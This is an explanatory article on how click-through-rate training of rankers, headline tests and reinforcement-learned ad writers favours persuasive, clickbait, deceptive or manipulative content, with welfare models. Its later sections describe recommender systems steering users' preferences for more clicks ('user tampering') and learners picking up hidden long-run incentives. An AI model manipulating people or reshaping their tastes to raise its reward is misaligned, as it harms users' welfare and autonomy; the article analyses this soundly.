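# Training on click-through rates: how it favours persuasive content and how it differs from serving users

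## What a click is and how systems learn from it

Click-through rate (CTR) is the share of an item's showings that end in a click. Publishers and advertisers use it to compare headlines and advertisements, and engineers also use it as a training signal, a measure that they adjust a learning system to increase. A feed trained on clicks ranks posts by how likely people are to click on them, and a language model trained the same way writes text that people are likely to click on. Critics object that such training amplifies whatever wins clicks (shows or produces it more often than some stated baseline would), and that what wins clicks is often not good for people. The usual reply is that a click is a person's own choice, so a system that learns from clicks serves what people want. Much of the dispute is about what information a click contains.

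Each showing of an item to one person is an impression. If a news site shows a headline 20,000 times and readers click on it 600 times, the click-through rate (CTR) is 600 ÷ 20,000, or 3%. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) defines CTR the same way and adds that advertisers generally treat it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Advertisers care about purchases, but purchases are rare, so the purchase rate is noisy. If one clicker in a hundred buys something, 600 clicks on an advertisement bring six sales, which are too few to separate the advertisement's effect from chance.

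People decide whether to click based on a title and perhaps a picture, before they know what the article or video is like. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, call what people see before clicking "exposure features" and what they see afterwards "content features", and they checked how often a click led to some sign of approval. In a TikTok dataset of about 1.5 million clicks, 39% ended in a thumbs-up, a favourite or a video watched to the end. In a news dataset, 69% ended with the reader staying longer than 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues tend to write as if the remaining clicks were all disappointments, which is too strong, because a viewer may leave a video halfway when she already has what she came for. Someone can also spend more than 30 seconds on a bad article.

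Two older studies differ on whether the appeal of a title predicts what people will think of the content. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014), which analysed experiments on a site where users vote for stories, found a correlation of 0.42 between a story's appeal at first sight and the chance that someone who had opened it would vote for it. *Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions* (2012) found very low correlations between an article's CTR and how often its readers shared it or commented on it. According to that paper, the likely reason is that interest in the topic drives the click, so everyone who clicked already has that interest. Voting and sharing are also different acts. A click therefore carries some information about the worth of the content, but how much depends on the site and on what counts as approval.

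A click log also doesn't record whether the content was true or whether the user regretted the click an hour later. It doesn't distinguish between people who did not click because they never noticed the headline, because they distrusted it, or because it told them all they needed to know.

### Three ways to train on clicks

Most feeds and advertising systems use a **ranker** to choose what to show. Engineers collect past impressions and label each one 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. A model takes in features of the person, the item and the setting, and predicts the probability of a click. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a click, the penalty is about 2.3 if the person clicks and about 0.1 if not, so over many examples the predictions move towards the true rates. The system then scores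 the available items, sorts them and shows those at the top. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) describes a commercial model of this kind for search advertisements, which has billions of weights, trains on more than a hundred billion examples and handles well over 100,000 requests a second.

Few platforms sort by predicted clicks alone. Advertising systems also consider the advertiser's bid. X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the feed as predicting the probabilities of various kinds of engagement (recorded reactions, including clicks) and combining them into a weighted score. Sorting by any score turns small differences in score into large differences in impressions. For example, if two posts with predicted CTRs of 3.1% and 3.0% compete for one slot, the 3.1% post gets every impression, even though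 the two are almost equally attractive.

A **headline test** compares headlines without a model of the reader. A publisher writes two or more headlines for one article, shows each to a random share of visitors, counts the clicks and then shows the winner to everyone else. A bandit algorithm (named after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine) does this continuously. After each batch of visitors, it sends more traffic to the leading headline but keeps some for the others in case the early lead was luck, which it often is. Suppose each of two headlines gets 10,000 impressions, and one draws 300 clicks and the other 330. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in five. A publisher who ended the test there would still send all later traffic to the leader.

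With **reinforcement learning**, the system writes the items as well as choosing among them. To predict how well a text will do before anyone has seen it, engineers train a reward model on pairs of texts from past tests, marking the one with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred. The language model then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring texts more probable. This cycle repeats many times without new clicks from the public. Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's advertisement writer, AdLlama, in broadly this way.

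The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out for human preferences in general. The chance that text A beats text B is exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)), where *r* is the reward, so it depends only on the difference in reward. A text whose reward is 0.5 higher wins about 62% of its comparisons. When the pairs come from click-through rates, a style that wins 62% of comparisons by a small margin gets the same reward as one that wins 62% by a wide margin, because the label on each pair records only which text won.

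### How the system's output becomes its next data

A ranker trains on clicks that its own earlier rankings made possible. *COPR* (2023), a paper on online advertising, describes a ranking stage that handles hundreds of advertisements. Only the top few reach the user and enter the log of clicks and non-clicks on which the model trains. An advertisement ranked fortieth is not shown, so the log contains no evidence that it should have ranked higher. According to *Confidence Ranking for CTR Prediction* (2023), operators usually gather fresh clicks for 24 hours, or for less than ten minutes in systems that learn online, before retraining the model and putting it back into service.

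Wang and colleagues describe a "vicious spiral" in this loop. Titles and covers cause clicks, so a model that fits the clicks well relies heavily on titles and covers. Items with strong titles and weak content then get more impressions and more clicks, and the next training set contains more of them. To test whether titles were distorting the ranking, they estimated the score each item would get from its exposure features alone and subtracted that estimate from the item's score. Ranking quality, judged only on clicks that ended in approval, improved by 11% on the TikTok data and 7% on the news data (on a standard measure of the top ten results). Hiding titles from the model mostly made the rankings worse, so titles evidently hold some information about what people will like as well as some that misleads. Training only on the approved clicks also did worse on TikTok, by about 12%, because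 there were too few of them. Clicks remain popular as training data in large part because they are so plentiful. All of these comparisons used logged data, so they did not measure how live users would respond to the altered rankings.

In a headline test, most of the new data comes from showing the leading headline, and a headline with an unlucky start has little chance to recover unless the algorithm reserves traffic for it. Editors add a slower feedback loop by writing more headlines like the winners, so the next test can begin with a less varied set.

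Reinforcement learning creates a feedback loop during training, since the language model learns from texts it has just written. In the simplest algorithm, the average push on an output equals its current probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the model's average. A rare style with a high reward therefore gains slowly at first, then faster as it becomes common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outputs to the goal of maximising expected reward, and argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model only works against this pressure. After release, a second loop can form if advertisers or publishers run the model's texts, because the clicks on those texts can supply the pairs for the next reward model.

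### How small advantages become large ones

The effect of that penalty has an exact formula. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the original model produces output *y*, *q*(*y*) for the probability under the new model, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

average reward − β × (average of log[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)])

with both averages taken over the new model's outputs. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

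*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a constant λ, and at the best *q* a small change in any one probability must not improve the total. That gives

*r*(*y*) − β(log[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0

and rearranging it gives

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

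where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Now suppose the original model uses some style, say a headline that opens with a question, 1% of the time. Suppose the style has a reward advantage of 0.5 over everything else, which is the 62% win rate from before, and β is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), or about 148. The odds of the style were 1 to 99 and become 148 to 99, so the new share is 148/(148 + 99), or about 60%. A style that wins a little over three comparisons in five has gone from one text in a hundred to three in five. The result is very sensitive to β:

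| Strength of penalty (β) | Multiplier on the odds | New share of a style that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for a summarisation task, so the settings researchers choose can produce either a negligible effect or a drastic one. But the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The example also assumes that every text in the style earns the same reward and that training runs all the way to the optimum. Real runs usually stop earlier, so a given model may be some way short of the 60%.

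Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty in place, every output the original model could produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and conclude nearly the opposite. They show that it turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability, so that at a β of 0.001 effectively one solution is left. Both papers are correct about the mathematics. In the bottom row of the table, the other styles keep a probability above zero, as the proof requires, but together they make up only 0.4% of the output. GX-Chen and colleagues' description is therefore more useful for predicting what readers will see.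 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts, qualitatively, that if the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β will tend to drive it towards even fewer outputs.

### Persuasion, clickbait, deception and manipulation

The formula multiplies a style by the same factor whatever the reason for its success. For users the reason matters a great deal. Imagine an article about a trial in which adults who walked for half an hour a day lowered their blood pressure by four points on average after 12 weeks. Its plain headline is "Trial reports on walking and blood pressure". An editor, or a model, could rewrite it in any of these ways without touching the article:

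| Kind | Headline | How it wins the click |
|---|---|---|
| Informative persuasion | "Half an hour's walking a day cut blood pressure by four points in 12-week trial" | Gives the reader a true and relevant reason |
| Clickbait | "This simple daily habit will change everything you know about your heart" | Promises more than the article delivers |
| Deception | "Walking cures high blood pressure, trial proves" | States something false |
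| Manipulation | "Been sitting all day? Your heart may not give you a second warning" | Uses fear and urgency to cut deliberation short |

All of these rewrites are persuasive content in the sense that matters for click training, because their presentation raises the chance of a click while what lies behind it stays the same. The borders between them are not sharp. Clickbait gradually becomes deception as its promise gets specific enough to be false. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Lying is one way to do that, so the deceptive headline is also manipulative, but the headline about sitting all day manipulates without a checkable falsehood. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, typically by exploiting missing information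 or biases such as limited attention. He mentions deception separately, alongside manipulation, as something the law should guard against. Raising the chance of a click does not by itself wrong anyone, and Sunstein also says that he likes recommendation algorithms and would be grateful to one that told him of a new book on constitutional law.

Engineers have given clickbait the most attention. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) defines "clickbait bias" as recommending items with sensational titles and poor content too often, and *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) calls clickbait one of the earliest recognised cases of recommenders not doing what they were supposed to do. Companies mostly responded by measuring more than clicks. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before coming back. Facebook also compared clicks with shares, and YouTube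 moved its recommendations away from clicks. Such measures catch articles that people abandon at once, but they are much less likely to catch a false headline on an article that people enjoy reading.

A click is also a poor guide to what people come to believe. A headline can get a click, change a belief or do a reader some good without doing the other two. Someone who scrolls past "Walking cures high blood pressure" may believe the false claim, but the log records only an impression without a click. Someone who reads the informative version may decide to take a walk and never open the article, which is logged the same way.

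### Three accounts of user welfare

A system improves a user's welfare if she is better off for having used it. Researchers measure this in different ways.

One is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources rated poorly for reliability. The researchers selected participants for this gap and excluded four who did not show it, so the study does not measure how common the gap is. The study is more useful for a distinction, taken from earlier work, between what a person would want if rational and informed, what is best for her, and what she thinks is morally right. A user who asks for more accurate news could mean any of these. People may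 also give the answer that sounds respectable, which is partly why Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an invented person.

Judgement in hindsight means asking users afterwards whether their time was well spent. Their answers can reveal regret, which a question asked in advance cannot, but they depend on memory and on users' mood when they answer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a similar standard in a mathematical model that splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self and measures welfare by the reflective self's judgement. In this model, higher engagement can accompany either higher or lower welfare.

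Researchers can measure well-being without asking users to judge the content. They record mood, life satisfaction or symptoms of depression, ideally before and after a change in what people see, and compare the results. This can detect effects that users never connect with their feed. The historian of science Rebecca Lemov, also in the Harvard Gazette, recalls an experiment reported in 2014 in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without their knowledge and found slight shifts in their emotional state. The researchers inferred that state from behaviour, so their measurement was itself a proxy.

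These accounts can disagree about one person and one article. A reader says in January that she wants less health advice in her feed. She clicks on the walking story anyway, and afterwards calls it a waste of five minutes. Then she starts walking to work, and by April she scores higher on a well-being questionnaire. The recommendation failed her by her stated preference and her judgement in hindsight, but it may have improved her measured well-being. A study of click-trained systems that used only one of these measures could find harm where a study of the same users with a different measure would find a benefit.

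## Mathematical models of when more clicks leave users worse off

Suppose a feed has one slot and two candidate items. Per 1,000 impressions, item A gets 100 clicks, each of which leaves the user better off by 1 unit on some measure of welfare. Item B gets 150 clicks, each of which leaves the user worse off by 0.2 units. A ranker trained on clicks predicts a CTR of 10% for A and 15% for B, so it shows B. Compared with showing A, this raises clicks by half but lowers the total value to users from 100 × 1 = +100 to 150 × (−0.2) = −30. The ranker predicted both click rates correctly, so better predictions would not help.

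The same ranker serves users well if each click on B is worth enough. At +0.8 per click, B's total is +120 and the ranker is right to show it. At +0.5 per click, B still does users some good, but its total is only +75 and they would do better with A. The two options break even when each click on B is worth two-thirds of a unit.

In general, let *c* be an item's clicks per 1,000 impressions and *v* the average value of a click to the user. The item's total value is *c* × *v*. If A's clicks do some good, replacing A with B helps users only when

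*v*B / *v*A > *c*A / *c*B

A 50% rise in clicks (*c*) can offset a fall of up to a third in the value of each click (*v*), but a 10% rise can offset a fall of only about 9%. Clicks are a good proxy among any set of items for which *c* × *v* rises with *c*. The simplest case is when every click has the same positive value. The formula leaves out any benefit to people who do not click.

A defender of click training can fairly ask where the −0.2 comes from, since a user who knew what lay behind B and acted on her own judgement would not click if it left her worse off. Several mathematical models offer possible explanations, and they place the fault in quite different parts of the system.

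### Users who go on longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* offers one model of when more engagement leaves users worse off, in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The model measures engagement by session length, so the nearest thing to a click is moving on to the next video. The platform wants to make the user happy but can observe only what she does.

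The user looks at items one after another. Each is worth *v* on average to her reflective side, and looking at it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could do with the time. The content's span, *q*, is the chance after each item that her reflective side still wants another. Its moreishness, *p*, is the chance that an item pulls her impulsive side straight on to the next one before her reflective side can decide whether to continue.

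A session then has two phases. While her reflective side is still interested, she gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she gets nothing from the content, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each costing her *W*. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

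net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective side also decides whether to visit at all. If the net value would be negative, she stays away and the session length is zero.

Take *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session (items) | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
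| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The user wanted two items, and each further item leaves her one unit worse off. Her sessions triple in length, and then she stops using the platform altogether, which the researchers compare to going "cold turkey". They prove more generally that when only moreishness changes, the setting that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

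The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether a change has left users better or worse off. Suppose it starts with the values in the top row and finds a change that doubles the average session from two items to four. If the change raised the span to 0.75 and the value per item to 3.25, the user's net value rose from 4 to 9. If it instead raised moreishness to two-thirds, her net value fell from 4 to 2.

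Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose the value per item rises with moreishness, as *v* = 3 + 2*p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, where she looks at three items and gains 5, compared with 4 when nothing is moreish. A platform that maximises session length goes well past this point, to sessions of about nine and a half items, where her net value is again zero. In this example, more engagement makes the user better off only until *p* reaches 0.5.

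The researchers prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for the user for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but less value per item. The second happens when a user is shown a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If the short video is worth 5 and satisfies her at once, she looks at one item and gains 4. If the series is worth 1.5 per item with a span of 0.75, she looks at four and gains 2. She has no impulsive side in this example and never regrets a video. As in the +0.5 version of item B, each click does her some good, but she gains less than she would have from the short video.

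These two causes also show when engagement is a good proxy. It works if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. Let *m* be the highest moreishness of any content, and suppose every item's value is within *d* of some typical value *v*₀. Then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2*dT* + *m*(*v*₀ + *d*)/(1 − *m*)

compared with the best content available, where *T* is the length of a session with that best content. With *m* = 0.05, *d* = 0.1, *v*₀ = 3 and *T* = 10, the loss is at most about 2.2 units out of roughly 20. Nearly all of that comes from the differences in value, because they add up over the session.

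The results about moreishness depend equally on the user having an impulsive side and on the decision not to count that side's enjoyment as welfare. The model gives the impulsive side its own utility but uses it only to determine whether the user carries on. Counting idle enjoyment as worth something would shrink her loss or eliminate it. Other assumptions matter less. The researchers also tried a version in which the value of each item fades steadily, instead of dropping to zero at a random moment, and the user behaves in much the same way. Her sudden departure, however, depends on her forecasting accurately how a visit will go. If she underestimated the pull of the content, she would keep visiting even though it left her worse off, and the platform would not get even that late sign of a problem. The model also keeps her tastes fixed, so it leaves out habits.

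One extension of the model is closer to clicking. After each item, the user sees several previews, and if one appeals to her impulsive side, she opens it at once. If each preview has a 10% chance of doing this, she opens one on impulse 10% of the time when shown a single preview, 41% of the time when shown five and 65% of the time when shown ten. More previews also give her reflective side more to choose from, so there is a number of previews that is best for her. A platform that tunes the number for engagement tends to show more than that, though not always, because a user who fears getting drawn in becomes choosier about what she will stay for.

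These results depend on the values of *p*, *q* and *v*, which the paper does not estimate for any real feed. They prove that longer sessions can go with unhappier users, but not how common this is across feeds or evenings. The paper does suggest three ways a platform could check its own content. It could survey people after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. It could insert suggested breaks and see whether people leave as soon as they reach one. Or it could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among a shrinking number of visitors are a bad sign.

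### Creators who find tricks cheaper than quality

So far the platform has chosen from existing content, but publishers and video makers respond to how it ranks content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this response as a game. Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality and how many "gaming tricks", such as a sensational title, to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort to do so. Quality makes the user better off, while tricks make her worse off. The platform shows her the most engaging item among those she would accept, and she accepts any item at least as good for her as her outside option, which has a value of zero.

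In the simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = *a* + quality − tricks/*t*

creator's cost = quality + *g* × tricks

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *g*, which is below 1, is how much tricks cost, and *a* is the baseline utility she gets from an item made with no effort of either kind. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item and pays the cost of making it either way.

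Suppose that all users are the same, with *a* = 1 and *t* = 1, and that tricks are free. A plain item gives the user a utility of 1 but scores zero for engagement. A rival adds one unit of tricks, which lowers the user's utility to zero and raises engagement to 1, so the platform shows the rival's item. Another creator adds half a unit of quality, and the user will then tolerate 1.5 units of tricks. With that many tricks, the user's utility is still zero, but engagement is now 2. Each improvement in quality lets a creator add more tricks, and competition makes creators add as many as the user will tolerate.

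In this model, the best articles tend to have the most sensational titles. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in tweets from an audit of Twitter and found a weak positive correlation between how angry a tweet seemed and how many favourites it had. However, favourites are a questionable measure of quality because they are also a form of engagement.

In their main result on welfare, Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and the baseline *a* is positive, engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than a platform that picks at random from the items they would accept. Under random choice, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so nobody makes any effort and the user gets *a*. Under engagement ranking, she gets zero if tricks take no effort. If they do take effort, some creators use fewer tricks than she would tolerate, so she keeps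 part of the baseline, but on average she still gets less than *a*.

If the baseline is zero or negative, users gain exactly zero under both random choice and engagement ranking. When effortless content is worse than the outside option, creators under random choice add only enough quality to make an item acceptable, or add none. Under engagement ranking, creators use tricks that cancel out any benefit users would get from quality.

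The result therefore depends on effortless content having some value to users. That is plausible for holiday photographs from friends, but much less so for news, where an article that took no effort contains no reporting. Random recommendation does well in this model only because it does not reward effort of any kind. Where good work takes effort, users need a recommender that rewards it.

The assumption that users are identical also matters. With two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which engagement ranking beats random recommendation and others in which it loses. It could win because content aimed at fussy users can leave easygoing ones better off. With a baseline of 1, an item with one unit of quality and two of tricks gives a fussy user whose tolerance is 1 a payoff of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so she only just accepts it. The same item gives an easygoing user whose tolerance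 is 2 a payoff of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because she minds the tricks less. The two kinds of user are fairly similar in the cases where engagement ranking wins and very different in the cases where it loses. Both sets of cases come from a watch-time version of the model, which gives more weight to easygoing users' gains and losses, and the result requires that extra weight.

The constructed examples show that more clicks can leave users better or worse off, but they don't show which example a real platform resembles. Even whether more clicks help or harm a real, mixed audience is therefore an open question.

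If users are identical, the model implies that making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people consume. Creators still have to use tricks to win, so they put more of their effort into tricks and less into quality. Tricks must take no effort for average quality to match what an ideal ranker, which could see quality directly, would achieve. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking algorithm could help, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But higher quality doesn't always leave users better off. If a platform followed this advice until tricks took no effort, and the baseline were positive, its items would be as good on average as under the ideal ranker but would contain enough tricks to cancel their entire benefit to users.

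Ranking by engagement may also leave the platform with less engagement. When users differ widely in tolerance, creators have to choose which kind of user to aim at. Each creator can then hope to win only a small part of the audience, and so has less reason to invest in quality. In one example with *N* kinds of user and tricks that take no effort, the average quality people consume is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking, compared with two-thirds under quality ranking. With enough kinds of user, engagement can also end up lower than under quality ranking, even though engagement ranking gives the most engagement from any fixed set of items. This doesn't happen when users are identical.

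The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that creators adapt. If the stock of articles is fixed, the theorem doesn't apply, and the comparison again depends on the *c* × *v* of the existing articles. The model also assumes that users know exactly how much good an item will do them before they consume it, which fits clickbait badly. Nobody in the model falls for a misleading headline, so no one ends up below zero. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge an item's value in advance. If users could be fooled, engagement ranking could do worse than the theorem implies. The formulas above are for a platform that counts retweets, and the results carry over to watch time, but the paper describes the click version only in words. In that version, zero is the point at which a user quits the platform.

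### Tastes that the system never discovers

Users can lose out even if they never click on impulse and creators use no tricks. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models every click as a sensible choice of the best item on offer. But a click shows only that the user liked the item enough to choose it, not how much they liked it.

On each visit, the platform shows the user two items, and she picks one or neither. Popular items have a moderate value to everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to the rest, with an average of zero across all users. If one user in a thousand is a fan, niche items are worth 999 to her. Values also vary randomly from item to item, so people don't always make the same choice.

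With two popular items on the screen, a user picks something 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, that rate rises to almost 100% for fans of the niche item and falls to 76% for everyone else. Because a user can click only once per visit, a fan can add at most 16 percentage points to the click rate, even though there is no limit to how much she can enjoy the item.

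Whether looking for fans increases engagement depends on how rare they are and how much the platform values future visits. Suppose each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, so that all visits together count as much as 100 immediate ones. Each fan the platform discovers brings it about 15.5 extra clicks, and testing someone who isn't a fan loses it about 0.1 clicks. If one user in a thousand is a fan, testing a thousand users gains 15.5 clicks and loses about 100. A platform that wants only engagement therefore never shows niche items and never finds out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues prove that, however much the platform values future visits, showing only popular items maximises engagement when fans are rare enough.

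A pure engagement maximiser in this model neglects rare tastes but finds fairly common ones. If ten in every thousand users are fans, looking for them gains the platform about 155 clicks and loses it just under 100, so the search is worthwhile for clicks alone. At this degree of patience, the platform breaks even at roughly one fan in 160 users.

The remedy that Besbes and colleagues propose is to start every user with one popular item and one niche item. The platform updates its estimate of whether she is a fan after each choice, and switches to popular items only once the estimate falls below where it started. With very rare fans, a single visit usually settles the matter, because a fan nearly always picks the niche item and anyone else picks it only about 9% of the time. Compared with showing only popular items, the results in the limit of very rare fans are:

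| Weight of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The platform observes only what people choose when they have a real alternative, and never measures utility. A test visit loses few clicks because there are two slots, so someone who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one. The visit cuts the click rate of someone who isn't a fan from 84% to 76%, whereas if the platform could show only one item, it would cut the rate from 73% to 27%.

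The 53% follows almost entirely from setting the average value of niche items to zero, so it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate of what real platforms lose. Under that assumption, the rarer the fans are, the more intensely they must love the content. One fan per thousand at a value of 999 contributes about as much in total as one per hundred at 99. If the one fan per thousand instead valued niche items at 5, still well above the popular items' 1, discovering her would be worth about 316 units over all her visits. The other 999 users lose about half a unit each while the platform tests them, or 500 units in total, so looking for her would do more harm than good. With a value of 999, she gains nearly 100,000 units from the same search. The figure also depends on how good the popular items are. If they are worth 3 instead of 1, the gain for a very patient platform falls from 54% to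 about 27%.

Besbes and colleagues relaxed some of the other assumptions in simulations. The platform no longer knew how tastes were distributed, and users' liking for niche items varied continuously instead of taking one of two values. The platform showed a mixture of both kinds of item for a fixed number of visits, then only the kind the user had chosen more often. Exploring still reduced a patient platform's engagement very little, and it still gave users much more utility when only a small share of them liked niche items. But the simulations kept the average value of niche items at zero, so they don't test the assumption that matters most. The model also leaves out boredom, tastes that change over time and conflicts within a user's own preferences.

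A system can also miss niche tastes because its data are limited. Many recommenders predict what one person will like from what similar people liked, and with limited data they can reliably detect only the strongest patterns. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, show that such a system can miss a minority's preferences entirely and recommend popular items to people who would rather have something else. Other users can repair this by deliberately interacting with niche items they don't particularly want, so clicks that misrepresent users' tastes can improve recommendations. These users have to do it enough for the system to detect the pattern, but not so much that it mistakes them for members of the minority.

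Fedorova and colleagues tried the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep track of books. They simulated a campaign by 80% of the users whose main interest was the 30 most popular books. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and the system's overall accuracy hardly changed. Getting 80% of real readers to take part would be difficult. In the researchers' survey of 100 recommendation platform users, 32 had ever interacted with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds.

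## Whether a click-maximising system would change its users

The models in the last section mostly hold people's tastes fixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing those tastes than by simply showing people what they already like to click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a sceptical blog post, quotes him: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

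A system can get more clicks from a predictable user because it can more often show him what he wants. Suppose a man clicks on an article only if it suits his mood, and on any given day he is equally likely to want sport or politics. Whichever the feed shows him, he clicks half the time. If he came to want politics nine days in ten, a feed that always showed politics would get a click 90% of the time, even though he was no keener on reading. Predictability isn't enough by itself, since someone who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

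Russell's argument needs four premises:

1. People's tastes respond to what they see.
2. Some tastes yield more clicks than others.
3. Training credits the system for later clicks as well as the next one.
4. The system can find a sequence of items that moves people towards the tastes that yield more clicks.

### The next click and the ones after it

Suppose a feed shows a user one article today and one tomorrow. She has a 30% chance of clicking on a cookery article on either day. Her chance of clicking on a political article is 20% today, but seeing one today would raise it to 50% tomorrow.

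| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Politics | Politics | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows the user cookery, because she has a 30% chance of clicking on it and a 20% chance of clicking on the alternative. Her tastes don't change, so it shows cookery again tomorrow. A system that maximises clicks over both days shows the alternative first, giving up 0.1 expected clicks today to gain 0.2 tomorrow. It would choose cookery only if its designers counted a click tomorrow as worth less than half a click today.

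Suppose instead that her chance of clicking on politics is 35% today and everything else stays the same. Both systems show politics on both days, and her tastes shift as before. But the shift played no part in the choice, because politics was already more likely to get a click. Here the systems drift with her through the ordinary feedback loop, whereas the long-horizon system in the first version steered her.

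Her clicks alone can't distinguish the two cases. They differ because, if the system's choices had no effect on her tastes, it would have shown her cookery in the first case and politics in the second. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a system as exploiting "user tampering" if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

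### Short-sighted learners that act as if they looked ahead

By this reasoning, a ranker trained only on the next click could drift but should never steer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this safeguard can fail. (The term in their title means a change that a system causes in its own future inputs.) They built a small game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both its present choice and its previous one:

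| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the algorithm to value only the current reward, so it should defect, and a plain learner almost always did. When they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the learners often cooperated. None of them looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when the selection took place. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection. It had mostly tried cooperating just after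 rounds in which it had also cooperated, when the rewards were higher.

A company that tests several versions of a ranker and keeps the one with the best retention after three months makes a similar selection by hand. So even if a ranker's code refers only to the next click, its developers may be selecting for long-run effects.

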